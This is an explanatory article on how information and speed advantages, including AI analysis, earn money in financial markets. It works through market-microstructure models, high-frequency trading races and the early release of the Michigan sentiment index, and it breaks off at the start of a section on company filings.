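# Unequal access to AI analysis in financial markets and who gains from it

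## How an information advantage earns money in a market

Investors have long paid to learn things about companies before other people do. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of this work by reading company reports, news and price records and estimating what a share, bond or currency is worth. Anyone with a phone can use some of this software, but other systems are available only to the few firms that can afford to build them, buy data for them and run them on large numbers of processors. Traders therefore have unequal access to AI analysis. People disagree about who pays for the profits of traders with better systems, and about whether cheap public tools shrink the gap.

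A retail investor is an individual who trades for themselves. An institutional investor is an organisation, such as a pension fund or a mutual fund, that trades for itself or for clients. A hedge fund is a lightly restricted private fund, open mainly to wealthy and institutional clients, that may borrow money and bet on falling prices. Any of them may have an information advantage, which is the ability to estimate an asset's value better or sooner than the people they trade with. The advantage earns money only when someone agrees to trade at a price that the better-informed side knows to be wrong.

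### The market maker and the spread

Someone who wants to sell a share immediately needs a buyer, and usually no other investor wants to buy it at that moment. A market maker is a trader who meets this need by continuously offering to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a slightly higher one, the ask. The spread is the difference between the best bid and the best ask in the market. Traders often state it in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent, so a spread of 2 on an asset priced at 100 is 200 basis points.

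Part of the spread covers ordinary costs, such as the risk of holding assets whose price may fall. Another part comes from differences in knowledge. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) isolates this part by assuming that the market maker has no costs and that competition drives its expected profit to zero. A spread still appears, because a customer who accepts the market maker's price may be doing so because they know something the market maker does not. Economists call the market maker's resulting loss adverse selection.

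In a simple example, an asset will turn out to be worth either 110 or 90 with equal probability, so its expected value is 100. A fraction m of traders already know which value is correct, and they buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90. (An informed trader who owns none of the asset can sell short, which means borrowing some and selling it.) The other traders buy or sell with equal probability, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Glosten and Milgrom mention job promotions, unemployment and the needs of different stages of life. Traders arrive one at a time and trade one unit each, and the market maker cannot tell which traders are informed.

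What should the market maker charge a buyer? If the asset is worth 110, the next order is a purchase with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which is (1 + m)/2, because all the informed traders and half of the rest want to buy. If the asset is worth 90, only half of the uninformed buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore puts the chance of 110, given that someone wants to buy, at (1 + m)/2. A market maker that expects to break even asks for the expected value given a purchase:

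ask = 110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

The same steps for a seller give a bid of 100 − 10m. The spread is 20m, which is the informed fraction multiplied by the difference between the two possible values. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) gives the same expression as the textbook result.

With m at 10%, the market maker sells at 101 and buys at 99. An uninformed buyer pays 101 for something worth 100 on average, and an uninformed seller receives 99 for it, so each loses 1 on average. An informed trader pays 101 for something worth 110, or sells for 99 something worth 90, and gains 9 either way. Out of 100 traders, the 90 uninformed lose 90 in total and the 10 informed gain 90. The market maker breaks even, passing money from the uninformed to the informed. Gains and losses match for every m, since the uninformed lose (1 − m) × 10m per arriving trader and the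 informed gain m × (10 − 10m), which is the same amount. A retail investor's losses can thus fund the profit a hedge fund makes from its analysis, even if the two never trade with each other.

Glosten and Milgrom call the informed traders insiders, but add that they may be people with unusual skill in processing public information. The arithmetic doesn't require secret information, so a trader who reads the same annual report as everyone else but understands it better belongs to the informed fraction, m.

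The market maker also learns from the orders. After a single purchase in the example, it raises its estimate of the chance that the asset is worth 110 to 55% and moves its quotes from 99 and 101 to 100 and about 102. A run of purchases pushes the price towards 110, so the price gradually comes to reflect what informed traders know. Price informativeness is the usual term for how well today's price predicts the asset's eventual value or earnings.

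In this example, uninformed traders trade at any price. In Glosten and Milgrom's full model, they can refuse to trade. The market can then close if too many traders are informed or if the informed know too much, because no pair of prices allows trade to occur and the market maker to break even. The closure tends to last because without trades nobody learns from orders. Feys (2025), in *Axiomatic Market Making*, derives a similar threshold from different assumptions. In that model, one part of the spread covers the cost of holding the asset and another grows with the fraction of traders who are informed. Trading stops once the total spread exceeds what customers will tolerate.

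Nobody can observe m directly in real markets, so researchers look for indirect evidence of it. They look for spreads that widen when some traders are likely to know more, or for abnormal returns, which are returns above what the risks taken would explain.

### One informed trader, or ten

Glosten and Milgrom's traders each deal in a single unit, so the model can't show how much an informed trader should buy or sell. Kyle (1985) addressed that question in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. In the one-period version of his model, a single informed trader knows what the asset is worth and chooses how much to trade. Uninformed traders submit a random quantity at the same time. Market makers see only the sum of all orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that sum. The uninformed orders help hide the informed trader's order, because market makers can't tell whether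 a large total reflects good news or chance buying by uninformed traders.

An informed trader's expected profit depends on two standard deviations (typical distances from the average). One is the standard deviation of the asset's value, σv, which measures how much there is to know. The other is the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net order, σu. Market makers raise the price by λ for every share in the total order. An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth d dollars more than expected, and who buys x shares, can therefore expect a profit of (d − λx) × x. This profit is greatest at x = d/(2λ), where the trader's own buying has removed half of the mispricing. Market makers anticipate this and set prices so that they expect to break even, which makes λ equal to σv/(2σu). Averaged over the possible values of d, the informed trader's expected profit is ½ × σv × σu.

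If σv is $2 a share and σu is 10,000 shares, every thousand shares in the total order move the price by 10 cents. When the asset is worth $2 more than expected, the informed trader buys 10,000 shares, pushes the price up by $1 on average, and earns the remaining $1 on each share, or $10,000 in total. The average profit over all possible values is also $10,000, and the uninformed traders lose exactly that amount. Doubling the uninformed volume would double the profit, because the informed trader could hide an order twice as large.

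Now let M traders know the same thing. Each has to reckon with the others' orders as well as their own, and none of them gains by holding back for the sake of the group. Their combined buying uses up M/(M + 1) of the mispricing on average, and each of them expects

σv × σu / ((M + 1) × √M)

Dridi and Germain (2009), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give this formula as the case of perfectly informed traders in a more general model. With one trader (M = 1), it reduces to Kyle's ½ × σv × σu. With ten traders, the denominator is 11 × 3.162, or 34.79, so the result is $20,000 / 34.79, or about $575.

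| Traders with the same knowledge | Each expects | Together | Average part of the mispricing that trading removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $4,714 | $9,428 | 67% |
| 10 | $575 | $5,750 | 91% |
| 100 | $20 | $1,980 | 99% |

Going from one trader to ten cuts each trader's profit by 94%, although each still knows exactly what the asset is worth. Most of the information's value came from being the only one who had it. Competition also shortens the time the advantage lasts. With repeated trading, Kyle's single trader releases the information gradually over the whole period. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave several traders the same information and found that they compete so aggressively that most of it enters the price very rapidly. As the interval between trades shrinks to zero, all of it enters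 the price immediately.

The collapse depends on the traders having the same information. Dridi and Germain modeled traders who each receive the correct signal with a separate error added. They found that these errors weaken competition, because each trader responds less strongly to an uncertain signal, which leaves the others more room to profit. Under their formula, the ten traders in the example above would do best if the typical error were about $3.74 a share, nearly twice the uncertainty about the asset. Each would then expect to earn about $745 instead of $575. Ten funds are arguably closer to the case of identical information if they run the same model on the same data, and closer to Dridi and Germain's case if their models and data differ.

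The two models appear to disagree about how additional informed traders affect the uninformed. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, raising the informed fraction from 10% to 20% doubles the loss on each uninformed trade, from 1 to 2. In Kyle's model, the uninformed lose most when exactly one trader is informed, and ten informed traders cost them $4,250 less than one does. The results differ because of the volume of informed orders. Each informed trader in Glosten–Milgrom trades one unit, so a larger informed fraction means more informed orders for every uninformed one. Kyle's single informed trader already trades the most profitable amount, and additional informed traders mainly worsen the price for one another. A new analytical tool could increase uninformed traders' losses by bringing informed trading to assets that nobody had studied closely, or reduce them by giving one trader's exclusive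 knowledge to rivals.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked why anyone would keep paying for information if competition drove it so thoroughly into prices. They were challenging the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices at any time fully reflect all available information.

Suppose prices fully revealed what informed traders know. A trader who had paid for research could then stop paying, get the same information from prices, and do just as well. Every trader would reason this way, and all research would stop. But prices would then contain no information, so the first person to pay for some would profit. Because neither situation can last, a market with fully revealing prices has no equilibrium if information costs money.

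In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random variation in the supply of an asset keeps its price from revealing everything informed traders know. Anyone can pay a cost c to observe part of the asset's return. Traders who have not paid cannot tell whether a high price reflects others' good news or a low supply, so they can infer only part of what informed traders know. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the benefit of paying shrinks. The number of informed traders settles where both groups do equally well after the cost of information is counted.

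In equilibrium, the uncertainty (measured as variance) left to someone who sees only the price is e^(2ac) times the uncertainty left to someone who has paid for the information, where a is the traders' aversion to risk and c is the cost of the information. If a × c is 0.05, the uninformed face about 10.5% more uncertainty than the informed. Halving the cost reduces the difference to about 5%. Cheaper information therefore makes prices more informative and narrows the gap between the two groups, but some gap remains as long as the cost is above zero. More noise does not change how informative prices are in this model, because it attracts just enough additional informed traders to cancel its effect.

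With Kyle's numbers, if it costs $1,000 to learn the asset's value, six traders will buy the knowledge. Each expects to make $1,166 before subtracting that cost, but a seventh buyer would reduce this to $945. If the cost drops to $100, thirty-three traders will buy it, and their trading removes about 97% of the mispricing. In both cases, the buyers spend most of what they take from uninformed traders on the research.

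An information advantage that everybody can buy on equal terms therefore earns roughly its cost. Lasting profits require an obstacle to competitors, such as a data supplier that accepts only a few clients, or research costs that are lower for one firm than for its rivals. Grossman and Stiglitz acknowledged that they did not ask whether society benefits from more informative prices.

### What early knowledge is worth to everyone else

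*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that will later become evident to everyone, such as tomorrow's weather or an earnings figure that a company will publish in the morning. Discovery reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a new alloy.

His example is an economy of identical people who own corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn that pay out only after a good harvest or only after a bad one. A claim on one unit costs 0.3 units of present corn for a good harvest and 0.5 for a bad one. One person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. That person sells the claim on 80 bad-harvest units, knowing it is worthless, for 40 units of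 present corn, uses them to buy 133 more good-harvest units, and ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. A bolder speculator would put everything into good-harvest claims and wait for the news, which would raise their price from 0.3 to 0.5. Wealth worth 200 units of present corn would then be worth 333.

If everybody hears the news at once, prices adjust and each person consumes what they would have consumed anyway, so the community as a whole would pay nothing for the forecast. Anyone who profits by hearing it early does so entirely at other people's expense, and any real resources spent obtaining it are wasted.

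The conclusion changes when people can act on the news by producing something different. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now in return for 2.5 more units next year, payable either after a good harvest or after a bad one, but not both. At the original prices the bad-harvest option is worth more (2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, against 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), so everyone chooses it. A public forecast of a good harvest makes everyone switch to the good-harvest option, which leaves the community better off. A secret forecast changes no investments, because even the person who holds it does better by investing for the bad harvest and selling the resulting claims at their higher market price. Society gains only once the news spreads, although a speculator who has already taken a position has good reason to spread it.

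Private rewards for knowing early can therefore far exceed the social benefit and attract too much spending on information. Hirshleifer concluded that once production is taken into account, there may or may not be overinvestment. In financial markets, much depends on how early the knowledge comes and what anyone outside the market could do with it. Learning a year sooner that a product is failing could redirect a good deal of investment, while hardly any company builds or cancels a factory because a share price moved a millisecond sooner.

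### Five things that can be unequal

In the models, being informed is a single condition. In practice, traders can be unequal in at least five ways, and an AI tool may change only one of them.

Speed is the simplest information advantage. Two firms see the same public announcement, but one firm's order reaches the exchange before a market maker has withdrawn its old price. The faster firm buys at that price before the market corrects it, a practice called latency arbitrage. For a few thousandths of a second, it is one of the informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

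*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) uses two investors to illustrate the difference between having better data and interpreting data better. The first visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders that appear in no public record. The second uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit, but only the first brings a new fact to the market. Competitors with an equally good model could quickly match the second investor's interpretation of existing facts.

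A trader with more computing power can have an advantage over another with the same data and AI model. One fund might run the model every night on all the filings of several thousand companies, while another can afford to cover only a few dozen. How much the extra computation earns depends on the competition. In Shimao's model, its value falls once the price reflects rivals' calculations.

Even when everything else is equal, investors differ in how skillfully they use the tool. Two retail investors pay for the same chatbot. One asks it whether a share will go up. The other gives it a company's last two annual reports, asks which accounting assumptions have changed, and checks the answer against the originals. A cheaper subscription does not reduce this difference in skill, nor does it give either investor a supplier's order book or a faster connection to the exchange.

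## Competition for speed, from the telegraph to high-frequency trading

Traders paid for faster news long before they had computers. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter used carrier pigeons to bring share prices across a gap in the telegraph network between Brussels and Aachen, because the birds were several hours faster than the train. In 1851 a telegraph cable under the English Channel linked London to Paris, and Reuter moved to London that year and founded the news agency that still has his name. The Atlantic cable of 1866 cut the delay between London and New York from more than a week to hours. From 1867 the stock ticker, a telegraph receiver that printed prices on paper tape, brought the latest New York trades into the offices of brokers who rented one, while everyone else waited for a messenger or a newspaper.

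Exchanges became electronic in stages. Nasdaq opened in 1971 by showing dealers' quotes on screens, although customers still traded by telephone. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began sending small orders to its trading floor electronically, and a year later the Toronto Stock Exchange started to match some orders by computer. London's dealers left the exchange floor for screens and telephones in 1986, and in 1997 the London Stock Exchange added an electronic order book, which is a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The exchange's computer fills the best-priced offer first and, among offers at the same price, the one that arrived earliest. Trading floors had similar rules, but a computer can rank two messages that arrive a millionth of a second apart, while a person on a floor could hardly tell which of two shouts came first.

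Software also took over much of the brokers' work. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, give the example of a pension fund that wants 30,000 shares of IBM. The fund might once have hired a floor broker to buy a few at a time over the day to avoid driving up the price. A program can instead split the order and choose the time and price of each piece. Such algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing in the late 1990s to about a third of US trading volume a decade later. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading whose profit depends on reacting within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or microseconds (millionths).

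### Automated quoting and cheaper trading

Spreads narrowed over the same years, but that alone doesn't show that algorithms narrowed them. A change at the NYSE in early 2003 let Hendershott and his co-authors test whether they did. Until then, the exchange's specialists, the human market makers in charge of each share, had published the best bid and ask by hand. The exchange replaced this with autoquote, software that issued a new quote whenever the order book changed. Trading programs then got faster feedback and became more active. Because the exchange switched its shares over in groups, the researchers could compare shares that had autoquote with shares still waiting for it.

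Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could not see which orders came from computers, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume as a proxy. For the largest shares, messages rose from about 35 a minute at the start of 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005. When autoquote raised this activity, spreads on large shares narrowed, mainly because adverse selection fell sharply. A market maker with a program can withdraw an outdated quote before someone else trades on it, and so needs less compensation for trading with better-informed customers. The published version of their study (2011) reached the same conclusion about large shares.

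The researchers found no significant benefit for smaller shares, although their test was weaker there. They were surprised to find that market makers, the traders who supply quotes, earned more per trade than before. The losses these traders avoided were larger than the discount they passed on to customers, possibly because good algorithms took time and money to build and the best ones faced little competition at first. The study is good evidence that automation made trading in large shares cheaper. But because it covers every kind of algorithmic trading, including pension funds' order-splitting programs, it cannot isolate the effect of firms that use their speed to trade against other people's outdated quotes.

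### A race from Chicago to New Jersey

Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trade in a data centre near Chicago. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Funds that hold shares of the companies in the index trade on exchanges whose computers are in New Jersey. Both follow the index, so a jump in one price means the other is about to move.

Suppose a market maker in New Jersey offers to sell 1,000 shares of such a fund at $500.00 each. The futures price then jumps, and each share is now worth $500.05. Until the market maker changes the quote, anyone can buy the shares for five cents less than they are worth. News of the jump reaches several firms' computers at almost the same moment. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, while the other firms send orders to buy at $500.00, usually with an instruction to trade immediately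 or not at all. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, the buyer gains about $50 at the market maker's expense. The other buyers get nothing, and the market maker gets a notice that the cancellation came too late. A new offer soon appears at about $500.05.

Firms pay heavily for the chance to be first. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 that ran nearly straight between Chicago and the New York area and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave networks soon cut it to below 9, because radio waves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass fibre. Firms also rent space for their servers inside the exchange's own data centre, a practice called colocation, and subscribe to its fastest data feed. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*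 (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also lists transoceanic cables, rooftops next to exchanges and trading programs built directly into hardware.

The same US share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on any of them can also leave outdated quotes on the rest, just as a move in index futures can.

### Why more competitors do not shrink the prize

In Kyle's model, ten traders with the same knowledge earn far less in total than one would. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found that competition works differently in a speed race. They studied the price gaps that briefly open between S&P 500 futures and the largest fund that tracks the index. Faster firms cut the median duration of a gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the gaps did not become rarer, and the typical profit from trading on one hardly changed.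 The researchers valued trading on these gaps at about $75 million a year.

Their explanation starts with the fact that an exchange must put one message first, even when everyone in the race is equally fast and has the same public information. If a market maker has nine equally fast rivals, it sends one message to cancel its offer while they send nine orders to buy, so the exchange processes the cancellation first only one time in ten.

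A small example shows what this does to the spread. Investors trade a share 100 times an hour, one share at a time, and each pays half the spread, h cents, to the market maker. Public news moves the share's value by 5 cents ten times an hour. Each time, whoever wins the race gains 5 − h cents from the market maker, unless the market maker cancels first. If N equally fast firms take part, including the market maker, then

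market maker's income per hour = 100h − 10 × (5 − h) × (N − 1)/N

each other firm's income per hour = 10 × (5 − h)/N

Any firm could do either job, so the two incomes must be equal. This gives 100h = 10 × (5 − h), and h is about 0.45 cents. N drops out of the equation, so investors pay about 45 cents an hour in total whether two firms compete or ten, although each firm's share falls from about 23 cents to 4.5. More firms will join as long as a share of the prize exceeds the cost of the equipment, and in the end they spend the whole prize on cables, antennas and servers. This is an extreme form of Hirshleifer's wasteful foreknowledge, since the winner learns the information only microseconds before the losers do.

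### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges stop processing orders one at a time. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price. If the futures price jumps during the interval, the market maker usually has time to cancel its outdated offer. If the jump comes too late, several fast firms will probably try to buy, but they have to compete on price instead of speed. Their bids push the price up towards $500.05, which leaves the gain with the market maker. Being 100 microseconds faster than a rival matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1% of a tenth of a second.

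A delay of a tenth of a second is no hardship for someone saving for retirement, but it is more awkward for a trader who buys in one market and sells in another and must wait to learn whether both orders have succeeded. An exchange that is alone in switching to batch auctions also risks losing customers to rivals that still trade continuously. In a talk summarised by a16z crypto, Budish argued that modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, and little from trading fees. Batch auctions would make much of what they sell worthless, so exchanges have little reason to switch. Taiwan's stock exchange had long matched orders in auctions every few seconds, but it moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

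Some exchanges have tried a smaller change called a speed bump, which delays incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds while it updates the prices of certain waiting orders that follow the wider market, so that nobody can trade against an outdated price. Other designs delay only orders that would trade immediately and let market makers cancel without delay. This protects market makers from losing races to faster traders, but critics object that it also lets them withdraw an offer just as a genuine customer accepts it. In 2020, the US securities regulator rejected such a plan from the exchange Cboe EDGA.

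Changes meant to reduce latency arbitrage are worthwhile only if it is a substantial cost, and for years nobody knew whether it was. The writer Michael Lewis called the market rigged in *Flash Boys* (2014), while the head of an industry lobby group dismissed widespread latency arbitrage as a myth.

### Finding races through their losers

Ordinary market data cannot show whether a trade was part of a speed race, because they leave out failed attempts to buy or cancel, which don't change the order book. A record that somebody bought 1,000 shares at $500.00 could reflect a pension fund's routine purchase or the end of a race among six firms. The exchange's message records do show the difference, because they contain every request traders send and every reply, including notices that an order could not be filled or that a cancellation came too late.

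Aquilina and his co-authors obtained these records through the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which has the legal power to demand them. The records cover the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timestamped each message on arrival, so the researchers could order them to the microsecond.

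The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade with, or cancel, offers at the same price in the same share at practically the same time. At least one attempt had to succeed and one had to fail, and at least one participant had to be trying to trade. Two messages counted as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a response to the first, which meant that both senders must have been reacting to something else. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and reply, and the fastest trader needed another 29 to react. The researchers calculated this window separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

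The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come close enough together to look like a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races in the average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

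A typical race was worth only about £2, or half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. In 29% of races, the winner had lost money ten seconds later, which suggests that some of the signals were unreliable.

Six firms won 82% of the races and were the first loser in 87%. Four of them mostly traded against other traders' outdated quotes. These four did 57% of such trading but had posted only 11% of the quotes traded against. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% of those quotes and did about 20% of the trading against them. On balance, money therefore moved from slower firms to a few faster ones, although the fast firms also took a good deal from one another.

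Slower firms have to recover these losses from their customers through the spread. Aquilina and his co-authors found that the winners' profits equalled 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, or 0.42 basis points of all trading. They compared the higher figure with an average spread of just over 3 basis points and estimated that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage. These figures depend heavily on how close together in time messages must be to count as part of the same race.

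| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races per FTSE 100 share per day | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Part of trading volume in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost in basis points, all trading | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Saving if latency arbitrage ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Yearly profits in share markets worldwide, 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

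A short window misses races between firms that are fast but not the fastest, while a long one may include traders who were reacting to the winner. Even the longest window leaves out firms that saw they were too late and sent nothing.

The worldwide figure of about $5 billion is much less certain than the London results. It depends on latency arbitrage taking the same proportion of trading everywhere, but US trading is spread over many more exchanges than British trading. It also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where closely linked prices may produce even more races. The same method gives about $7 billion for 2020, when markets were turbulent.

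The cost to someone buying £10,000 worth of shares is about 50 pence, and Aquilina and his co-authors think ordinary households needn't worry about it. A fund that trades £1 billion a year loses about £53,000. The money matters more to the six or so firms that collect it, and they have a strong reason to oppose a change.

### How long the fastest firms stay ahead

Nine weeks of data can't show whether the same kind of firm keeps winning. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency firms from 2010 to 2014. Sweden's financial regulator gave them records of trades in 25 large Swedish shares on every venue, with the name of each trader. To estimate each firm's speed, they measured how long it took to trade actively in a share after somebody accepted one of its quotes in that share, and used roughly the shortest of these times.

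A firm's speed rank mattered more to its earnings than its speed in microseconds. The five fastest firms, and above all the single fastest, earned much more than the others, even as the whole group became faster. The exchange in Stockholm introduced quicker colocation services in March 2011 and again in September 2012. Only some firms benefited, so the ranking changed, and those that moved up then earned more. This makes it less likely that the fastest firms earned more only because they were also the best run.

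The fastest firms reached more trading opportunities but did not earn more on each krona they traded, so they seem to have been no better than their rivals at working out what a share was worth. Only about half of the 16 firms reacted at close to the highest speeds. The rest may have used their computers for other purposes, such as combining information from news and other traders' orders.

Over the five years, revenue stayed just as concentrated in a few firms, although in an ordinary market new competitors should have eroded the leaders' position. Newcomers tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. In the journal version, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019) again found that a firm's rank in speed explained large differences in performance. The results fit Budish's argument that somebody always has the lead, however fast the market becomes. The same firm does not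 necessarily keep that lead, since an upgrade to the exchange's equipment was enough to reorder the ranking.

### What a trading firm's revenue can show

The largest electronic trading firms now earn far more than these estimates of latency arbitrage. Citadel Securities, a US market maker that shares a founder with the hedge fund Citadel, took in more than $15 billion of net trading revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*, 2026). This already exceeded its record for all of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $3.4 billion, 29% more than a year earlier.

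Most of Citadel Securities' revenue probably doesn't come from knowing more than other traders. Its revenue for nine months is about three times the estimated yearly gains from latency arbitrage in all the world's share markets, although the comparison is rough because the estimate is for 2018 and the firm also trades bonds, options and other assets. A market maker earns the spread from customers who have no special information, and earns more when they trade more. It can also gain or lose when the assets it holds change in price. The newspaper attributes the record revenue to market turmoil, which increased trading, and the quarterly figures fit this explanation. Revenue must have averaged at least $5.8 billion in the first two quarters of 2026, so it fell by about 40% in the third, and the firm's knowledge or equipment is unlikely to have worsened that much in one quarter.

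Revenue is also a poor guide to profit, because a firm may spend much of it on staff, data and equipment. Market share is similarly hard to interpret, because a firm may handle a large part of all trading by predicting prices well, offering narrow spreads, or arranging for brokers to send it their customers' orders.

Records of individual trades are more useful because a researcher can check what the price did next. If it keeps rising after a firm buys, the firm probably knew something or reacted faster than others. If it doesn't move after the firm sells to a customer at the ask, the firm has simply earned its half of the spread. Baron and his co-authors applied both tests to the Swedish trades. When the fastest firms accepted other traders' quotes, prices moved further in their favour over the next ten seconds than they did for slower firms. The fastest firms also kept more of the spread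 on their own quotes, as one would expect if they cancelled outdated quotes in time.

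## News sold early and read by machines

The firms racing between Chicago and New Jersey react to prices that other traders have already moved. A program that receives news directly can act before any price has changed. From about 2007, data companies sold news in forms that programs could use. Some customers paid to get news before other people. Others got it at the same time as everyone else but used software to work out, within a fraction of a second, which companies an article concerned and whether it was good or bad for them.

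### Two seconds of the Michigan index

The University of Michigan telephones American households to ask how they see the economy, and combines the answers into the Index of Consumer Sentiment. An unexpected figure can move the whole share market. In 2007 the news and data company Thomson Reuters obtained the exclusive right to distribute the index. By 2013 it was paying $1.1 million a year for that right, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the New Statesman. Thomson Reuters released each figure in stages, according to *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017).

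| New York time | Who received the figure | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:54:58 | About a dozen high-speed clients, in machine-readable form | Over $6,000 a month |
| 9:55:00 | Other Thomson Reuters clients | Ordinary subscription |
| 10:00:00 | Everyone, on the university's website | Free |

The university already charged for an early look before 2007. About 150 subscribers, mostly banks and brokers, paid thousands of dollars a year to hear the figure first in a conference call, but they all heard it at the same time. Thomson Reuters advertised the two-second lead to algorithmic traders, while most other investors learned of the lead only from press reports in June 2013.

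New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, had begun to examine that April whether the early release broke the state's securities law, according to *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The company maintained that its tiered prices were legal and gave way only when his office threatened further action, according to *Thomson Reuters to suspend early peeks at consumer confidence data* (Roush, 2013). From 12 July all its clients received the index at 9:55:00, still five minutes before the public. In January 2015 Bloomberg took over the distribution and began releasing the index to everybody at 10:00:00.

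According to Talking Biz News' *Is providing information early a crime*, Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, objected that the attorney general's theory would have banned Reuter's carrier pigeons. The comparison is inexact because Reuter got his lead by carrying prices faster than anyone else, while Thomson Reuters created one by withholding a finished figure from its other clients for two seconds.

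### Who lost to the early readers

Hu and colleagues examined trading in S&P 500 futures around 54 releases between January 2009 and June 2013. In the second that began at 9:54:58, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, worth about $175 million, compared with 87 contracts, worth about $5 million, in a normal second. The price fell by 10.4 basis points on bad news and rose by 6.9 on good news, and more than 85% of the movement came in the first 200 milliseconds. The price did not drift further after 9:55:00, when the other clients got the figure, so anyone who traded then got a price that already reflected the news.

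The researchers concluded that the early release may even have protected slower investors. Fast traders who get a figure early compete with one another and use up their advantage before anyone else reacts. If everyone gets it at once, the fast traders still react first, but slower investors are now trading too. To test this, Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with a survey of service companies and other non-manufacturers that had always been released to everyone at the same time. Until July 2013, the price typically moved a further 3.1 basis points between one and five seconds after a surprise in the company survey, but there was no such drift after the Michigan index. Once the early release ended, a drift of 0.9 basis points appeared after the Michigan index too.

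The combined estimate of the effect is 3.19 basis points, but only 1.31 of this comes from the change in the Michigan index. The other 1.88 comes from a decline in the drift after the company survey, which was not statistically significant by itself. The market also reacted much less to all these surveys after mid-2013. The finding that prices adjusted within 200 milliseconds is therefore better supported than the claim that selling the figure early made the market work better.

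Wu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using 118 individual shares. Their data, from January 2008 to August 2009, identify the trades of 26 high-frequency firms and show who posted each offer and who accepted it. Assuming that traders closed their positions a few seconds after the general release, the researchers estimated that the 26 firms made up to $41,637 in total over 40 releases by accepting offers in the first second of early access, but only about $6,000 in the next second.

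The same data show who took the other side of these trades, here for positions opened at 9:54:58 and closed at 9:55:04.

| | From accepting offers | From having posted them |
|---|---|---|
| 26 high-frequency firms | +$41,637 | −$33,356 |
| All other traders | +$36,352 | −$44,659 |

Traders with waiting offers lost about $78,000 to those who accepted them. High-frequency firms were on both sides, so as a group they took only about $8,300 from everyone else. The division between the two groups is imprecise, because the data include the trading desks of some large brokers among the other traders, and some of those desks were also fast.

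The two studies can both be right because they describe different people. An investor who waited until 9:55:00 lost nothing, but a market maker who had not cancelled orders in time lost money, as did anyone who had left an order to buy at a fixed price and forgotten about it. Hu and colleagues accept that some people lost money this way but consider the losses small. The number of futures contracts on offer fell by two-thirds in the five minutes before a release, and they estimate that early readers could gain at most $21,208 per release from outdated orders in that market. A dozen clients together paid about $72,000 a month for two releases, so they presumably expected to profit in other markets too.

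Extrapolating from their 118 shares to the more than 7,000 listed on the two main US exchanges, Wu and colleagues estimate a profit of about $2.5 million, or about $62,000 per release. This is probably too high for shares alone, because large companies produced 97% of the profit and make up a third of the sample but a much smaller part of the whole market. However, the estimate leaves out futures, options and funds.

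### Company filings that arrived late

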